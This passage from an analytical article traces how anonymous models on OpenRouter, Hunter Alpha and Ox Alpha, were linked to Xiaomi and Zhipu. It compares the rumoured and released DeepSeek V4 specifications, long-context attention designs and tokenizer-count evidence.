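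Reuters' second story reuses much of the first but leaves out the most useful technical evidence. It no longer quotes Dewhurst, who had argued from reasoning style, and it drops Ozkul's conclusion that Hunter Alpha was "likely not DeepSeek V4", along with his reasons. The only comment it keeps from Ozkul is that the speculation was understandable given the model's timing and advertised capabilities.

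The result is unfair to Ozkul, who had been right but sounds in the second story as if he is excusing a mistake. The story also mentions the matching specifications and the knowledge cutoff, which had pointed to the wrong company, but not that a tester had found differences from DeepSeek's models before Xiaomi came forward. Reuters probably cut the passage for space, because the question of who made the model was now settled. TechRepublic kept both men's views in its March 19 report.

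A change of wording in the second story also introduced an error. Hunter Alpha's training data "extended to May 2025" in the first story but "extended back to May 2025" in the second, which would make that month the start of the data instead of the end.

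## April to August 2026: the real DeepSeek V4 and another anonymous model

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, five weeks after Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was its model. People could then compare the March rumours with the real V4. They could also ask again whether DeepSeek had tested V4 in public before the launch, since Hunter Alpha had not been that test.

### What DeepSeek tested in its own chatbot

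If DeepSeek did test V4 publicly, it most likely used its own chatbot, which had gained a context window of one million tokens on February 11. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reported that the company announced a "long-text model test" three days later, and took this for late-stage testing of V4. By April, TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 may launch this month* (2026) called the February version V4's test version, as if that were settled.

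DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives this reading some indirect support. To hold a million tokens of text in memory, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the space that V3.2 needs, and the smaller one needs 7 percent. DeepSeek was short of computing power that spring. Its service went down for almost 12 hours in late March, its longest outage up to then, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026). Free million-token chats would have been far cheaper to offer with V4's design than with V3.2's.

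But very few chats come close to a million tokens, so the saving may not have mattered much. The chatbot had also told a reporter that it probably belonged to the V3 series. DeepSeek may have been testing V4, or a V3 model with a longer context window.

The evidence from April is no clearer. On April 7 a programmer on the Chinese social network Weibo posted a screenshot of a DeepSeek test page with three new modes, Fast, Expert and Vision. The next day Fast and Expert appeared on DeepSeek's website, and many users guessed that Expert mode ran a light version of V4. TechNode took the Vision button as confirmation that V4 would handle images, which turned out to be wrong. The button showed only that DeepSeek might offer a vision mode on its website, possibly using a different model.

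No anonymous model on OpenRouter seems to have been V4. DeepSeek had millions of users of its own, which was apparently enough for testing.

### V4 as released

DeepSeek released two models as previews. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion (285 billion according to DeepSeek's model card for V4), of which 13 billion are active. Both have a context window of one million tokens. In its launch statement, as translated in Muller (2026), *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, DeepSeek promised a million "words", which would be more text than a million tokens. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and change them.

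This table compares the V4 that people expected in March with the models that actually existed:

| | V4 as rumoured | Hunter Alpha | MiMo-V2-Pro | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1 trillion | 1 trillion | over 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 to 37 billion | unknown | 42 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Context window (tokens) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
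| Input | text and images | text and images | text | text | text |
| Knowledge cutoff | May 2025 (from DeepSeek's chatbot) | May 2025 (its own answer) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Attention design | DeepSeek Sparse Attention | unknown | mostly sliding-window layers, some global | two kinds of compressed attention | two kinds of compressed attention |

Hunter Alpha matched the rumoured V4 better than the real V4 did. The rumoured total of one trillion parameters was too low for V4-Pro and more than three times too high for V4-Flash, and the rumoured range for active parameters fits neither. In March, developers had taken Hunter Alpha's size as evidence that it was DeepSeek's, but they were comparing it with a wrong number. Hunter Alpha's listing also included image input, which neither V4 model has. V4 had been expected to generate pictures and video too, but neither model does.

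The rumour that V4 would have a million-token context window proved the most accurate. DeepSeek's model card doesn't give a knowledge cutoff, so DeepSeek's own documents don't establish whether V4 has the May 2025 cutoff that impressed people in March.

DeepSeek used one of the two techniques that the bank Nomura had expected in V4. That technique, mHC, gives a model several parallel streams of information and mixes them between layers. The mixing weights are never negative, and every row and column of the table that holds them adds up to one, which keeps the signal from growing out of control as it passes through dozens of layers. The other technique, a lookup table for fixed knowledge called Engram, is not among V4's new features. It appeared in September in V4's successor, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

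The claim that V4 beat its rivals at programming in DeepSeek's internal tests is only partly supported. DeepSeek drew 30 coding tasks from its own research and development. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4: a million-token context that agents can actually use* (2026) reports that V4-Pro passed 67 percent of them, compared with 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. If every task counted equally, V4-Pro trailed Opus by one task. On SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro scored 80.6 percent, below the 83.7 percent predicted in anonymous leaks. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models.

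DeepSeek seems to have kept V3's tokenizer largely unchanged in V4, although it added a special marker for tool calls. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page on the August revision of V4-Pro, lists a vocabulary of 129,280 entries, compared with about 128,000 for V3. Before April, whether V4 would keep the old tokenizer was the main uncertainty in using token counts against the DeepSeek theory. In hindsight, comparing Hunter Alpha with V3's tokenizer in March would have been a fair test.

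### Two ways to read a million tokens

DeepSeek and Xiaomi used different methods to make long texts practical to process. In Xiaomi's model, most layers can reach back only 128 tokens, while a few global layers keep the whole text in full detail. DeepSeek gives its layers access to the whole text but stores it in compressed form, keeping only the most recent part in full.

V4 uses two kinds of summaries, in layers that mostly alternate. One kind merges every 4 tokens into a single entry. A small, fast component scores these entries and picks the most relevant ones for the current token, which is the idea behind DeepSeek Sparse Attention in V3.2. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens shrinks to about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to use them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

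For a text of *N* tokens, and leaving out those recent tokens, two neighbouring layers of V4 store about

*N*/4 + *N*/128 ≈ 0.26*N*

entries, where two ordinary layers, with one entry per token, would store 2*N*. That is about an eighth. For Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has six sliding-window layers for each global one, the figure is about a seventh for a long text. The two designs therefore cut the number of entries by similar amounts. (The entries themselves differ in size, so this doesn't show which model needs less memory.)

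Each method has a drawback. A summary can lose the detail a question depends on, and Xiaomi's model relies almost entirely on a few global layers to connect distant parts of a text. On a test of finding the right passages in long conversations, V4-Pro's accuracy stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and fell to 0.59 at a million. Hugging Face notes that a window of a million tokens is "just capacity, not performance". The gap between the two was large in Xiaomi's next release.

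### MiMo-V2.5-Pro and what its files confirm

In late April Xiaomi released the large model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, this time with open weights. Outsiders could now download it together with its tokenizer. Xiaomi lists MiMo-V2-Pro as the model's predecessor on the release page, so it belongs to the same line as Hunter Alpha.

The specifications in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the page that accompanies the files, fit what the company had said in March. The model has a context window of one million tokens and 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, the same number Xiaomi had given for MiMo-V2-Pro. The one trillion on Hunter Alpha's listing therefore looks like a rounded figure.

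The ratio of sliding-window to global layers is the one figure that doesn't match. Xiaomi had announced 7:1 for MiMo-V2-Pro, but the new model has 60 sliding-window layers and 10 global ones, a ratio of 6:1. Xiaomi may have changed the design, or "7:1" may have been a loose way of saying that one layer in seven is global. The second explanation is at least as likely, because changing the ratio would have meant retraining much of the model within weeks, and the parameter counts hardly changed.

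The same page includes results from GraphWalks, an OpenAI test that fills the prompt with a network of randomly named points and lists which point leads to which. The model must then find, for example, all the points exactly three steps from a given start. The older model, MiMo-V2-Pro, got rapidly worse beyond 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it scored 0.00 on both parts of the test, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.37 on one part and 0.62 on the other. Since the two models are so alike in size and design, better training probably explains most of the improvement.

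Hunter Alpha was an even earlier build than MiMo-V2-Pro, and Xiaomi had said it improved the model's handling of long texts after the anonymous test. Hunter Alpha could probably accept a million tokens, as listed, but it probably couldn't reason over them.

Anyone who saved token counts from Hunter Alpha could also still check them against the published tokenizer. A match could confirm only the model family, because the tokenizer files come from a later model.

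People have kept using both model lines since. A revised V4-Flash was the second most used model on OpenRouter in late August, and Hugging Face has counted about 59,000 downloads of MiMo-V2.5-Pro in a month.

### Ox Alpha

Another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, beat V4-Flash to first place. It appeared on August 20 on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It accepted text, images and video, and had the same context window as Hunter Alpha, 1,048,576 tokens. OpenCode offered it free for a week with almost no limit on use, and said the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day.

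By August 25, Ox Alpha had processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in seven days, twice as many as V4-Flash, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*. Hunter Alpha had reached about one trillion in its first week.

Most guesses favoured Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai and had tested GLM-5 as Pony Alpha in February. But two days after the launch the question was still open. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, mentioned a competing tokenizer analysis that pointed to Microsoft's MAI models, and quoted the AI analyst Andrew Curran, who found people "less sure of anything" than the night before. The article doesn't give the counts behind the Microsoft theory, so we can't easily tell where that analysis went wrong, but it does show that the reliability of a tokenizer analysis depends on which strings and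 candidate models the analyst chooses.

Jonathan Turner posted the fullest collection of measurements on X on August 25. *Jonathan Turner* (2026), a summary of the post by the browser company Tabbit, credits the work to YFarmX, unclecode, Ben Davis and Security Kid. Turner didn't repeat their tests, and Tabbit couldn't recheck the post when it edited its summary in September. The numbers are therefore third-hand, but specific enough for others to test.

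The strongest result was a token-count comparison on 50 strings:

| Candidate | Strings with the same token count as Ox Alpha |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 50 of 50 |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | 18 of 50 |
| Gemini (Google) | 11 of 50 |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 50 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 9 of 50 |

The wrong tokenizers agreed with Ox Alpha on 9 to 18 of the 50 strings, so a few matches mean very little, but a match on all 50 is strong evidence. The result is also clearer than the one for Pony Alpha, which missed one string when compared with the tokenizer of Zhipu's much older GLM-4. This time the testers had a current Zhipu model to compare with.

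A second clue came from video. A model that accepts video converts each clip into tokens, and the number depends on how its software samples and divides the frames. Four clips produced 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens on both Ox Alpha and GLM-5V-Turbo, a Zhipu model that can process images. The sample is small, and two of the clips gave the same number, but the matches at 884 and 1,064 are unlikely to be coincidences.

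The third clue was that Ox Alpha's servers returned error messages identical, byte for byte, to those of the public GLM-5.3 service, including two internal codes, 1210 and 1214. OpenRouter had disguised such messages for an unreleased OpenAI model, but nobody seems to have thoroughly disguised Ox Alpha's.

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter listed similar grounds for suspecting Zhipu in *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* and added that Ox Alpha's answers were nearly identical to those of Zhipu's models. On its own, this comparison of style would have been as open to doubt as the one used to link Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek.

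Late on August 26, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was its own model. The company's post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* describes the model as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha". TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that Zhipu also put the weights on Hugging Face.

### Better evidence than for Hunter Alpha, with limits

The case for DeepSeek in March had relied mostly on the listing and the model's statements about itself, both of which Hunter Alpha's maker could write as it pleased. The Ox Alpha testers instead measured by-products of the service and compared several companies' models, this time including Xiaomi's.

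Their three main clues had different weak points, which made the agreement between them more convincing. The token counts could have matched because another company had built its model on Zhipu's open weights. The error messages could have matched because Zhipu's servers were running somebody else's model. For both clues to be misleading, Zhipu would have had to host an outsider's model that used Zhipu's tokenizer. That was possible, but much less plausible than Zhipu testing its next release.

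The measurements still didn't identify the model. GLM-5.3 was text-only and GLM-5V-Turbo had a window of only 200,000 tokens, so Ox Alpha couldn't be the public version of either. Turner therefore named the GLM family but no specific product, and only Zhipu could supply the name "GLM-5.3-Flash".

Nobody could tell the model's size from its vocabulary either. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and is less than half the size of GLM-5. The model impressed people so much that an outsider who knew only that the tokenizer was Zhipu's might well have expected something larger.

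According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, 34 of the model's attention layers use a method in the style of Moonshot's Kimi Linear, and the other 11 combine two techniques from DeepSeek. The connections between layers follow the mHC design of DeepSeek V4. If the testers had seen the architecture but not the token counts, they would have had good reason to suspect Moonshot or DeepSeek.

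The tests also didn't show what hardware the models ran on. Zhipu said that Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test, its first attempt to serve so much traffic on them, but it didn't name the chips.
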